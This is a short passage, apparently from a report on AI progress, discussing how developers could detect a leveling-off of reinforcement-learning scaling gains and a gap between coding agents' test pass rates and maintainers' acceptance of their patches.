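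Developers could find out sooner whether progress is leveling off by fitting ScaleRL's curve to each generation of models on the same reliable set of hard tasks. If larger models and new environments no longer raised the estimated ceiling by more than the 2-point error, these usual remedies would have stopped working. If the ceiling kept rising but each gain took far more computation, the cost of that computation would limit progress.

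Progress could also level off only in the parts of software work that tests miss. Agents would then pass more tests, but maintainers would not accept a larger share of the patches that pass, and programmers would spend as much time correcting them as before. To detect this, evaluators would need to repeat studies such as METR's review by maintainers with each new generation of agents, because test scores would keep rising.
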